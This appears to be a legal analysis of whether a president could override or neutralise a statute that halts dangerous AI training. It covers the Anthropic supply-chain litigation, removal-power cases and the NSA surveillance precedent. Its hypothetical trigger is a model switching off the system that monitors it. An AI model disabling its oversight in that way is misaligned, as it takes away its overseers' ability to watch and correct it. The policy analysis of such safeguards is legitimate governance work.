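*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is one of the Court's clearest uses of tier three, although it did not concern the armed forces. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for murder. Police had violated a treaty by not telling him that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the United States had to reconsider the cases of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas law did not allow Medellín another hearing.

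The Court held, six to three, that Texas could ignore the instruction, and Texas executed Medellín that August. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the treaties did not change American law by themselves, and that Congress had passed no statute to carry out the international ruling. He also concluded that Bush had acted against the understanding on which the Senate approved the treaties by making the ruling binding on his own authority. Roberts accepted that the president had compelling foreign policy reasons but held that they did not give him the power to make law.

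In case A, the president is also telling someone outside the executive branch to act as if the law were different. He has less to rely on than Bush did, because no treaty requires the company to train a model.

### Clearances and entry bans

Presidents do better when they ask judges not to second-guess a prediction. The Navy had refused Thomas Egan a security clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Court ruled five to three that the civil service board could not review that decision. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that deciding whom to trust with secrets means predicting how a person will behave, which outsiders are poorly placed to do.

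Blackmun also wrote that the president's authority to control access to security information comes primarily from the commander-in-chief clause and exists apart from any grant by Congress. Congress may still be able to limit a power it did not grant, and Blackmun expressly allowed for the possibility that Congress might provide otherwise. Government lawyers often quote his sentence about the commander-in-chief clause as if it described a preclusive power, meaning one that Congress cannot limit.

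*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) involved a very broad statute. President Trump had restricted entry by citizens of several countries, most of them mainly Muslim. Immigration law lets a president suspend the entry of "any class of aliens" if he finds that their entry would be detrimental to American interests. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-to-four majority, concluded that this provision gave the president deference in every clause. The challengers cited another section that forbids discrimination by nationality, but Roberts held that it applied to issuing visas, not to deciding who could enter.

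They also argued that hostility to Muslims was the real reason for the policy, citing Trump's campaign promise of a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslim immigration. The majority considered his statements but asked only whether the policy could reasonably serve a security purpose. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought this test was far too generous and compared it with the Court's acceptance of the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War.

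### The Alien Enemies Act

Trump's wider claims since 2025 have also mostly rested on statutes. In March 2025 he invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets a president detain and deport citizens of an enemy country during a declared war or an "invasion or predatory incursion" by a foreign nation or government. He proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was working with Venezuela's government to carry out such an incursion. The administration flew more than 100 men to a prison in El Salvador under the Act before most of them could see a judge.

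The Supreme Court has ruled only on procedure in the Alien Enemies Act cases. In *Trump v. J.G.G.*, in April 2025, five justices held that detainees had to file individual habeas cases in the districts where the government was holding them. All nine agreed that the government had to give them notice and a chance to object. Later that month, while officials were already loading detainees onto buses, the Court issued an overnight emergency order to stop further removals from Texas, as Techdirt's *Supreme Court Pumps The Brakes On Trump’s Use Of The Alien Enemies Act* (2025) recounts. In May the Court held by seven to two that about 24 hours' notice, with no explanation of how to object, was not enough.

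Lower courts did rule on the main question. In May 2025 Judge Fernando Rodriguez, a Trump appointee, accepted the proclamation's account of the gang's activities but held that they were not an "invasion" or "incursion" as those words were understood in 1798. A judge in Pennsylvania ruled for the president. In September a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled against the president two to one. Judge Andrew Oldham argued in dissent that courts should not review a president's finding of an invasion.

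The full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision. On 13 August 2026 it dismissed the case without deciding whether Trump had used the 1798 Alien Enemies Act lawfully, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026). The government had already deported the three plaintiffs without invoking the Act, so the judges considered the dispute moot (Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act*).

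The Supreme Court may give a clearer answer in a case about another invasion claim. On 13 November 2026 it agreed to review a proclamation in which Trump declared an invasion at the border and blocked people arriving there from seeking asylum, according to Law360's *Justices Will Review If Trump Can Bypass Asylum At Border*. Immigration law lets people who reach the United States apply for asylum whether or not they arrived at an official crossing. The government relies on both the entry statute from *Trump v. Hawaii* and the president's constitutional powers. If the justices find that the statute does not permit the policy, they may have to decide whether declaring an invasion lets a president set aside a right Congress has granted.

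### The National Guard in Illinois

In October 2025 Trump took control of about 300 members of the Illinois National Guard, over the governor's objection, to protect immigration officers and their buildings from protesters near Chicago. He used a statute that lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". Federal judge April Perry found the administration's account of the violence unreliable and blocked the deployment.

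On 23 December 2025, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court left that block in place by six votes to three. The majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the regular armed forces, not civilian officers as the government had argued. The statute would then apply only where the armed forces could lawfully enforce the law. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use them for this unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it, and the government had not shown that either did.

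This is the Court's most recent case involving a commander in chief and an express criminal ban. The government argued that the Guard would be protecting federal staff and property under Trump's inherent powers, which in its view did not count as enforcing the law. That argument hurt its case, because the statute he had invoked covers only enforcing the law. The government did not claim that Trump could override the ban. The ruling was provisional, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result on narrower grounds. On 31 December Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

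### The government's exclusion of Anthropic

The lawsuits over Anthropic are the first in which courts have weighed a national-security claim about a frontier AI supplier. The Defense Department wanted the company to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and allow any lawful use of Claude. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He warned that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to the country and the second that it was essential to the country's defence.

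Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump wrote online that how the military fights was a decision for "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF" and told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth ordered military contractors not to do business with it. In March he formally labelled the company a risk under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged one label in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

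On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government narrowed its case. On 17 March a senior official swore that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from future updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The same official had emailed Anthropic the day after the label became final to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

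The statute at issue in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin held that a supplier openly insisting on contract terms does not fit that definition, no matter how much deference the department deserves. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The government admitted that no statute supported its ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

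But Anthropic lost its *Youngstown* claim. It had argued that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Trump the power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic's passing references to procurement laws and to Congress's power over spending did not show that Trump had clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. A challenger in case B would avoid this problem by citing a specific Act that forbids the project.

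The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other label while the case went on. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the label two to one, finding that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

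The law in the D.C. Circuit case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, did not require a bad motive. He thought it was enough that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because the definition also lists sabotage and malicious functions, which suggested to her that "manipulate" implies deception. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

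Katsas had to explain why the department could not keep the version of Claude it already had. He wrote that it cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A president in case C could quote that line against the argument that a training ban does little harm because existing models remain in use. This is a fair point about military need, but Katsas was deciding whether the department had used a power that Congress gave it. His reasoning would not allow the department to do what Congress has forbidden. Under a stop statute, Congress would already have weighed the need for newer models against the danger of training them.

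Both cases may continue for years. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin's decision blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But the label under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

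### Sorting the cases by tier

*Medellín* is the only ruling in the table whose majority opinion names the tier. The table places the other rulings by applying Jackson's definitions to what the court decided. "Tier one claimed" means the president relied on a statute whose reach was in dispute.

| Case | Tier | What the ruling rested on | Result for the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers (1971) | Two, or three if Congress's refusal in 1917 counts | Freedom of the press | Lost 6–3 |
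| Keith (1972) | Two | Protection from unreasonable searches | Lost 8–0 |
| *Egan* (1988) | One or two | No clear statute allowing outside review | Won 5–3 |
| *Hamdan* (2006) | Three | Congress's rules for military trials | Lost 5–3 |
| *Boumediene* (2008) | One | Habeas corpus | Lost 5–4 |
| *Medellín* (2008) | Three | No law making the international ruling binding | Lost 6–3 |
| *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) | One | A broad grant of power over entry | Won 5–4 |
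| Alien Enemies Act (2025–26) | One claimed | Notice and procedure only | Main question undecided |
| *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) | One claimed, probably three | Limits on the Guard and on military policing | Lost 6–3, provisionally |
| Anthropic, California (2026) | One claimed | A narrow definition of risk, free speech and fair procedure | Mostly lost, before one judge |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit (2026) | One | A broad definition of risk | Won 2–1, rehearing sought |

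Apart from the Jerusalem passport case, the president won three cases, all where Congress had granted him power or had not clearly limited it, and lost both cases that plainly belong in tier three. He won the passport case, also in tier three, because Congress does not share the power to recognize foreign states.

### Deference on facts and on law

Judges defer more on facts than on law. Judge Rodriguez's ruling on the Alien Enemies Act is the clearest example, since he accepted the president's facts but ruled against him on the meaning of "invasion". The lower courts' Guantánamo rulings after *Boumediene* show how much that deference can matter. In *Latif v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit told trial judges to presume that government intelligence reports accurately recorded what a prisoner had said. Judge David Tatel dissented, objecting that the reports were produced hurriedly in dangerous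 conditions. Prisoners still had the right to a hearing after that ruling, but they seldom won.

Courts do not always defer to the government on facts, however. Stewart and White did not think the government's predictions about the Pentagon Papers were strong enough, and Perry and Lin found that the evidence did not support the official story. Courts also check whether officials followed the required procedure. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Garcia (2026), partly reversed a decision that upheld the Defense Department's listing of DJI, a drone maker, as a Chinese military company, and sent the case back.

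This deference matters for how Congress words a stop statute. Under the weak draft, training may continue if the president certifies that national defence requires it. A judge would probably defer to that certificate, much as the majority in *Trump v. Hawaii* deferred to the president on the entry ban. Under the example statute, no finding by the president lifts the training ban, so a court could believe everything he said about the enemy's progress and still rule against him. Deference could help him only on the constitutional question, if a judge accepted his word that the training was part of a military campaign.

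### Whether a clear statute changes the result

The two Anthropic rulings are close to a natural experiment, because the company, the contract dispute and most of the evidence were the same but the statutes differed. The government lost under the law that said "adversary" and won under the one that said "any person." The judges also differed, and Katsas had worked in Trump's White House. But Katsas wrote that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, which suggests that the wording mattered.

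There is less evidence on what happens when a statute's wording cannot be read to allow what a president wants to do. Since 1952 the Supreme Court has never ruled on an explicit claim that a president's war powers let him violate a statute. The government did not make that claim in *Hamdan* or *Trump v. Illinois*. It made a similar argument in *Hamdi*, but the Court avoided ruling on it.

In *Padilla v. Rumsfeld* (2003), the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, enforced an express statutory ban against a wartime president. Federal agents had arrested José Padilla, an American citizen, at a Chicago airport in May 2002, and Bush had the military hold him as an enemy combatant. The court placed the detention in tier three because of the Non-Detention Act. By two to one, it held that the 2001 authorisation of force did not satisfy the Act and that the commander in chief had no power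 of his own to detain a citizen seized on American soil away from combat. In 2004 the Supreme Court threw out the ruling, five to four, because Padilla's lawyer had sued in the wrong district. The ruling is therefore not a precedent, but a judge might still find its reasoning useful in case B, where the project is also inside the country.

### Which disputes reach a ruling

The record may be misleading because presidents can choose which disputes to pursue to a final ruling. Padilla sued again in South Carolina and lost on appeal in September 2005. That November, days before the government had to answer his request for Supreme Court review, it charged him with different crimes and asked to move him to a civilian jail. Judge Michael Luttig, who had written the ruling in the government's favour, complained that this looked like an attempt to avoid the Supreme Court. The justices allowed the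 transfer and then declined to hear the case. The Alien Enemies Act case in the Fifth Circuit ended similarly, when the government used another law to deport the men who had sued.

If presidents abandon their weakest claims, the claims that reach judgment should be their stronger ones, and presidents have lost many of those. The law would then be less favourable to the override claim than the small number of rulings suggests. But other kinds of selection favour the president. A secret programme may never reach a judge, and the Supreme Court can decline a case it does not want, as it did in 1970 when Massachusetts tried to challenge the Vietnam War. Lawyers also remember famous defeats better than the many routine cases in which judges accepted the government's word. The share of losses in the table therefore does not measure how often presidents lose.

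The case law also has a gap because Congress seldom passes an express ban that a president wants to break. Justices can usually decide a case by interpreting an ambiguous law, and presidents can usually find some statute to cite. The example statute would leave little room for either, but a president in case B might still avoid a ruling. If he expected to lose, he could pause the training run or divide it into pieces below the statute's size limit, then ask the court to dismiss the case because the dispute was over. A court might refuse if the government could easily start again, as Lin did when the administration argued that it had stopped enforcing its measures against Anthropic.

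## Can the president fire or direct the official who holds the stop power?

The example statute bans nothing until the Director of AI Safety, a Commerce Department official, certifies a danger sign. The president might prevent that by dismissing the Director or telling the Director what to decide. He would then have no ban to defy and no need to claim war powers, so his power over the Director could matter more than his command of the armed forces. The pending bills constrain him even less, because under them a cabinet secretary "may" order a halt but does not have to.

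### Trump v. Slaughter

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court greatly strengthened the president's power to dismiss officials. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them only that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of those failings.

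Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered the government to let her return to work. The judge relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which had upheld the same restriction against President Roosevelt.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six Supreme Court justices sided with Trump. Chief Justice Roberts started from Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that a president needs assistants because he can't execute every law alone, and that he can answer for them only if he can dismiss them. Roberts found the same view in the First Congress, which set up the first departments in 1789 on the assumption that the president could remove their heads, and in *Myers v. United States* (1926), where the Court struck down a law requiring the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster.

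In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" and concluded that the commission held no executive power. Roberts answered that an agency carrying out Congress's instructions against private parties uses executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies. His opinion overruled what was left of the 1935 decision.

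An official who halts a company's training run is carrying out Congress's instructions against a private party. So if Congress gave the Director a fixed term and protection from dismissal, a court would very probably refuse to enforce the protection. The office would probably survive, because the Supreme Court has usually struck down an invalid removal clause and left the rest of the agency in place. The Director would then keep the stop power, but the president could fire the Director at any time.

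Roberts left open whether Congress can protect from removal the members of a body that only investigates and reports, or judges on specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. Justice Thomas did not join that part of the opinion.

The Court also said little about inferior officers, who work under a superior other than the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the justices had twice let Congress restrict the removal of certain inferior officers. Those precedents might help a Director whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. But the Court's recent cases confine this exception to officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority, so it probably would not cover an official who can shut down an industry's largest projects.

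Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She argued that the Constitution does not mention dismissal, and that Congress decided in 1789 only that the president could remove officers without the Senate's consent, leaving open whether a statute could limit his reasons. She also pointed to 140 years of practice, beginning with the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. Her reading of the 1789 debate is more convincing, since none of that year's bills would have limited the president's reasons. Lower courts must still follow the majority.

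The agencies she expected to lose their independence include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, probably the closest existing model for an AI safety board. She also noted that *Humphrey's Executor* was Justice Jackson's only example of a president losing in tier three. Jackson's test is still good law, but the president would now win that case. Roberts treated the removal of executive officers as a power that Congress cannot reduce, as he did in the immunity ruling.

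The ruling would also help a president who wanted a halt, because he could dismiss a Director who refused to certify. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, was uneasy about how much power presidents had just gained. He wrote that Congress gave independent agencies their powers by simple majority but may need two-thirds of each house to take them back from a president who vetoes the attempt. Congress would run the same risk if it gave an official the stop power.

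### The Federal Reserve's exception

On the same day, the Court protected governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, from dismissal at will. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook, accusing her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the bank. No president had previously tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

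In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices left in place an order keeping Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. Roberts held that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to answer it. A social media post telling her to resign "now!!!" provided neither. He did not decide whether the alleged fraud, if proved, would justify removing her.

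Roberts also held that Congress could constitutionally protect the governors. He treated the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private shareholders chose all or most of the banks' directors, and the founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would ruin the banks' credit.

Supporters of an AI safety board could make a similar case. A president may put the quick benefits of a new model ahead of avoiding a danger that might appear after he leaves office, just as he may want low interest rates before an election. Companies and foreign governments might also trust a safety finding more if the president could not dictate it. Sotomayor asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why this reasoning should apply only to monetary policy.

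The majority based its answer on history, and no federal body of the 1790s had the power to stop private engineering work on the ground that it was dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far and suggests that other agencies may need a founding-era counterpart to qualify. Justice Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, so a later Court might well narrow the exception.

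Congress also could not easily keep the stop power out of the president's control by giving it to the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the bank regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

A board that only tested models and published the results would have a better claim to independence, but it could not stop training. If its findings automatically halted training at private companies, the government would argue that the board was executing the law. In cases B and C, a further objection would be that officials outside the president's control were giving orders to the armed forces.

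### Telling an official what to decide

Firing an official is public and can go badly. When President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox in October 1973, he lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general in one evening before a third official carried out the order. Most presidents would rather have the official quietly make the decision they want.

The main Supreme Court case on whether a president can insist on that is *Kendall*, an 1838 dispute over payments to mail contractors. The contractors, Stockton & Stokes, claimed money from the Post Office, but Postmaster General Amos Kendall thought the claims were inflated. In 1836 Congress told the Treasury's solicitor to work out what the government owed and ordered the postmaster general to credit the firm with that sum. The solicitor awarded about $162,000, but Kendall withheld about $40,000 of it.

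The contractors asked a court in Washington to order Kendall to credit the rest. Lawyers on his side argued that he answered only to the president in carrying out the law. The Supreme Court rejected this and upheld the order. Justice Smith Thompson reasoned that the president's duty to see the laws executed cannot include a power to forbid their execution. When a statute gives an officer a specific task that leaves no room for judgement, the law rather than the president controls how he does it.

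*Kendall* gives weaker support to the stop than its supporters might like. President Jackson had not told Kendall to refuse, so the Court was answering a lawyer's argument rather than reviewing a president's order. Kendall's duty was also very simple. He had to credit an account with a sum that someone else had calculated, while deciding whether a model "acted to disable" its monitoring takes more judgement.

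Not all early presidents assumed they could direct such judgements. Thomas Jefferson wrote that he had no right to interfere with the work of the Comptroller of the Treasury, who settled public accounts, as Sotomayor noted in her dissent. But Roberts wrote for the majority in *Slaughter* that executive officials "exercise the President's power, not their own". He did not question what *Kendall* held about plain duties, though, and the two cases are compatible. A president may control how officials use their judgement, but he has no power to disobey a valid statute, so he cannot give them that power.

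Executive Order 14215, issued in February 2025, binds executive branch employees to the legal views of the president and the attorney general, which affects how officials read their duties. The order also covers independent agencies and requires them to send important draft regulations to the White House for review.

Suppose the attorney general wrote that a model "acts to disable" monitoring only if it intends to deceive its developer. A Director who disagreed would have to follow that reading, resign or risk dismissal. The order cannot change the statute, and a judge would interpret the words independently. But until a judge ruled, the president's interpretation would bind the one person who could start the ban. *Kendall* would help most if Congress defined the danger sign precisely enough to leave nothing to interpret.

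### Who else could hold the power

Congress might try to keep the stop power for itself. It could validly pass a new statute to halt a particular training run, but that would be slow and the president could veto it. A quicker method would be to let the House, the Senate or a committee order a halt by resolution, but the Supreme Court struck down that kind of provision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. A statute allowed either house of Congress to cancel such decisions, and in 1975 the House cancelled his. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that Congress can change the legal position of people outside the legislature only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. A committee has even less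 claim than a full chamber to cancel such a decision on its own.

Congress has kept writing committee vetoes into spending laws since 1983, and agencies often respect them because they want the committee's goodwill at the next budget. In case B, an objection from the committee that funds the Defense Department might work in the same informal way. Congress can also require the department to report a planned training run and wait 60 days before starting it, to give both houses time to pass a law.

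Another candidate is the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The president appoints the Comptroller General to a 15-year term but cannot dismiss him. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court considered a 1985 law that set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the deficit was going to exceed the limit, the Comptroller General calculated how much to cut from each programme, and the president had to order those cuts without changing them.

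The Court struck this arrangement down, again by seven to two, because Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution, even though it had never removed one. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that an officer who interprets a law in order to carry it out is executing it, and that Congress may not control such an officer.

*Bowsher* also suggests that issuing a binding certificate under the example statute would count as executing the law, even if the Director only reported facts. Congress cannot give that task to an officer it can remove, and after *Slaughter* it can rarely give it to one the president cannot remove. Giving the task to a private standards body would not solve the problem either, since in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Court objected strongly to a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors.

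Congress has more freedom over procedure. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission can act. The effect on a stop power depends on what happens when the commission cannot act. If a halt needs four votes out of five, the president can prevent it by dismissing two members. If a training run needs four votes to proceed, the same dismissals keep it illegal until the Senate confirms replacements. The law should also require four votes rather than four-fifths of the members in office, because membership can shrink. The FTC had only two commissioners left by the time the Court decided *Slaughter*.

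### A Director who is fired before certifying

Under the example statute as it stands, a company might report on a Monday that one of its models has switched off part of the system monitoring it. The Director tells the Secretary of Commerce that she will certify a danger sign on Friday. The president asks her to wait, she refuses, and he fires her on Thursday.

The Act does not protect her from being fired, and after *Slaughter* such a protection would probably have failed in court. If the Senate had confirmed her, the president might name an acting Director under the Vacancies Act, although lawyers dispute whether that law applies when the president fired the previous official. An acting official can usually serve for 210 days, which is longer than many training runs.

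The acting Director adopts the attorney general's narrow reading of the danger sign and announces that no event has required a certificate. The company in case A and the Defense Department in case B may lawfully keep training. A war in case C would make no difference. Because no ban is in force, the president never reaches tier three and never has to claim a power to override the law.

The new Director has the same duty to certify as the old one, so refusing may still break the law. *Kendall* would support a court order against him if the danger sign was indisputable. But the government would argue that he had used his judgement, and even if a lawsuit eventually succeeded, the ban would not be in force when it began.

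If the first Director had signed the certificate on Wednesday night, firing her on Thursday would have been too late, because the Act lets nobody withdraw a certificate. A careful president would avoid that risk by appointing someone unlikely to certify anything at the start of his term, or by leaving the office empty.

Congress could make it harder for the president to block the ban, even without protecting any official from dismissal. It could let any of several officials in different departments issue the certificate, so that the president would have to control all of them to stop it. It could also have the ban start ten days after a developer reports a possible danger sign, unless the Director publishes reasons for finding that none occurred. The Director could still publish bad reasons, but the president could no longer prevent the ban by leaving the office vacant or having the Director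 stay silent.

A deadline of this kind has a precedent. Under a law Congress passed in 1984, burying untreated hazardous waste would become illegal on set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency first issued treatment standards. Lawyers called these clauses "hammers". The agency had often missed deadlines, but it issued the last set of standards in May 1990, when the final hammer was due to take effect.

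### A ban that needs no official

Congress could also remove the Director from the trigger altogether. An invented version might read:

> Every developer, including every federal agency, shall publish a daily log of interruptions to the systems that monitor its AI models. If a log records that a model has switched off such a system for more than ten minutes, the prohibition in this Act begins at midnight. The prohibition takes effect without a finding by any official, and no official may suspend it.

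Now the president gains nothing by firing the Director on Thursday, because the ban began on Monday night. Anyone who continues a large training run on Tuesday is breaking the law. If the president orders the work to go on, he is in tier three and needs either another statute or the override claim. The attorney general can still issue an opinion that the log shows a fault and not an act of the model. That opinion would bind officials, but a judge could read the log and decide otherwise.

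Congress may make a law depend on a future event. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that ended duty-free imports of sugar and other goods from a country once the president found that the country was taxing American products unfairly. Unlike that law, the exception in the 1992 nuclear testing law did not require a finding by the president.

An automatic trigger also has drawbacks. A software fault lasting eleven minutes would set off the ban just as a dangerous act would, and under the example statute only a new Act of Congress could lift it. A foreign intelligence service might break into one company's computers and fake an entry to halt every large training run in the country. Other developers would also need to know that the ban had started before a court could fairly punish them, so the law would need to provide for public notice. A Director's judgement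 protects against all these problems, which is a good reason to have a Director if the president cannot simply replace her.

The automatic ban also depends on accurate logs. In case A the company keeps them, and it would lose a lot of money by recording the event. In cases B and C the Defense Department keeps them and would probably try to classify them. The inspectors who might check the company's or the department's logs work for the president. Because *Bowsher* does not prevent Congress's auditor from investigating, Congress could ask the Government Accountability Office to examine the logs and report its findings, but the office could not order anyone to stop.

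The Justice Department could still decline to pursue the company in case A, and the Supreme Court repeated in *Slaughter* that Congress may not take that choice away from the executive branch.

Still, a company that trains during a ban may face pressures that a company training while a Director hesitates does not. Its lenders, insurers and chip suppliers may have contracts that require it to obey the law, and if it has public shareholders, it may have to tell them that its main project is illegal. In cases B and C, those pressures would reach the contractors but not the department. The department's officials would have an order from the president, a legal opinion that binds them inside the government, and a statute that forbids the work.

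## What have presidents done when a statute barred a security programme?

In October 2001 President George W. Bush ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to conduct surveillance that a statute made a crime. The attorney general had certified the order as lawful, and NSA officials carried it out. Parts of the programme ran for more than five years without court orders.

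### The surveillance programme

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after Senate investigators found that presidents of both parties had wiretapped political opponents and activists in the name of security. FISA generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before listening to someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. Congress made FISA and the criminal wiretap laws the "exclusive means" for such surveillance, and made it a crime for officials to conduct it "except as authorized by statute". A president who ignores the procedure therefore starts in tier three.

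The Offices of the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) is the main public account of the surveillance that George W. Bush authorised after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The White House asked the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, whether his agency could do more, and he replied that it could not under existing law. Bush then authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without a court order if one party seemed to be linked to al Qaeda. He also authorised other activities, which later turned out to include collecting Americans' phone and internet records in bulk.

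Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, each time with a new intelligence assessment of the terrorist threat. Staff called these assessments the "scary memos". If a draft did not make a compelling case for renewal, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more.

John Yoo, who later drafted the 2002 interrogation memo, was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel allowed to know about the programme, and even his superior was not told. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first authorisation on the day he learned of it. The programme had already begun when Yoo issued his opinion defending it on 2 November.

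Yoo argued that Congress had not clearly stated in FISA that it meant to restrict the president in national security matters, and that such a restriction would be unconstitutional if it had. He described FISA as a "safe harbor", meaning that officials who followed its procedure were guaranteed to be acting legally but were not required to follow it. He mentioned neither *Youngstown* nor FISA's 15-day rule for declared wars.

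The attorney general's certificate was not legally required. Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, told investigators that it reassured the NSA and the private companies that were helping, and that it would be useful if Congress or an inspector general ever looked into the programme.

### The revolt of March 2004

After Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003, two other lawyers there, Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, read his opinions and found that he had misdescribed some of the activities he was defending. They worked out a better argument, based on Congress's 2001 authorisation of force, but could not make it cover everything the NSA was doing.

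On 4 March 2004 Ashcroft went into hospital with pancreatitis, and his deputy, James Comey, became acting attorney general. Comey refused to certify the programme unless the White House changed it. Vice President Dick Cheney warned him that he was risking thousands of lives. On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's room in intensive care and asked him to sign the renewal. According to Comey, Ashcroft explained his legal objections and then pointed out that Comey was the attorney general.

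The next morning Bush renewed the programme with Gonzales's certificate in place of the Justice Department's. The new text, which was classified, made the plain override claim that the president's authority as commander in chief displaced any contrary law, including FISA.

Goldsmith advised Comey that the president's decision bound the whole executive branch, so the Justice Department had no legal means of stopping the programme. Its officials could still resign, and Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, all drafted resignation letters. Mueller wrote in his that he was withdrawing the bureau from the programme. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone on 12 March. On 16 March Gonzales wrote to Comey that the president had already decided how the executive branch would interpret the law. The next day Bush dropped the activities that the department could not defend.

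The wiretapping continued after the revolt, now justified by Goldsmith's reading of the 2001 authorisation. In July 2004 the government also persuaded the FISA court to approve the bulk collection of internet records under a different provision.

### What the government argued in public

*The New York Times* revealed the wiretapping in December 2005. A month later the Department of Justice defended it in *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006), usually called the White Paper. The department first argued that the president has inherent constitutional authority to intercept enemy communications without a warrant, and then that Congress had confirmed and added to that authority. FISA allows surveillance that another statute authorises, and the department said the 2001 authorisation of force was such a statute. Citing *Hamdi*, it reasoned that the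 authorisation covered intercepting enemy messages, a traditional part of war, just as it covered capturing enemy fighters. By claiming implied authorisation, the department placed Bush in tier one.

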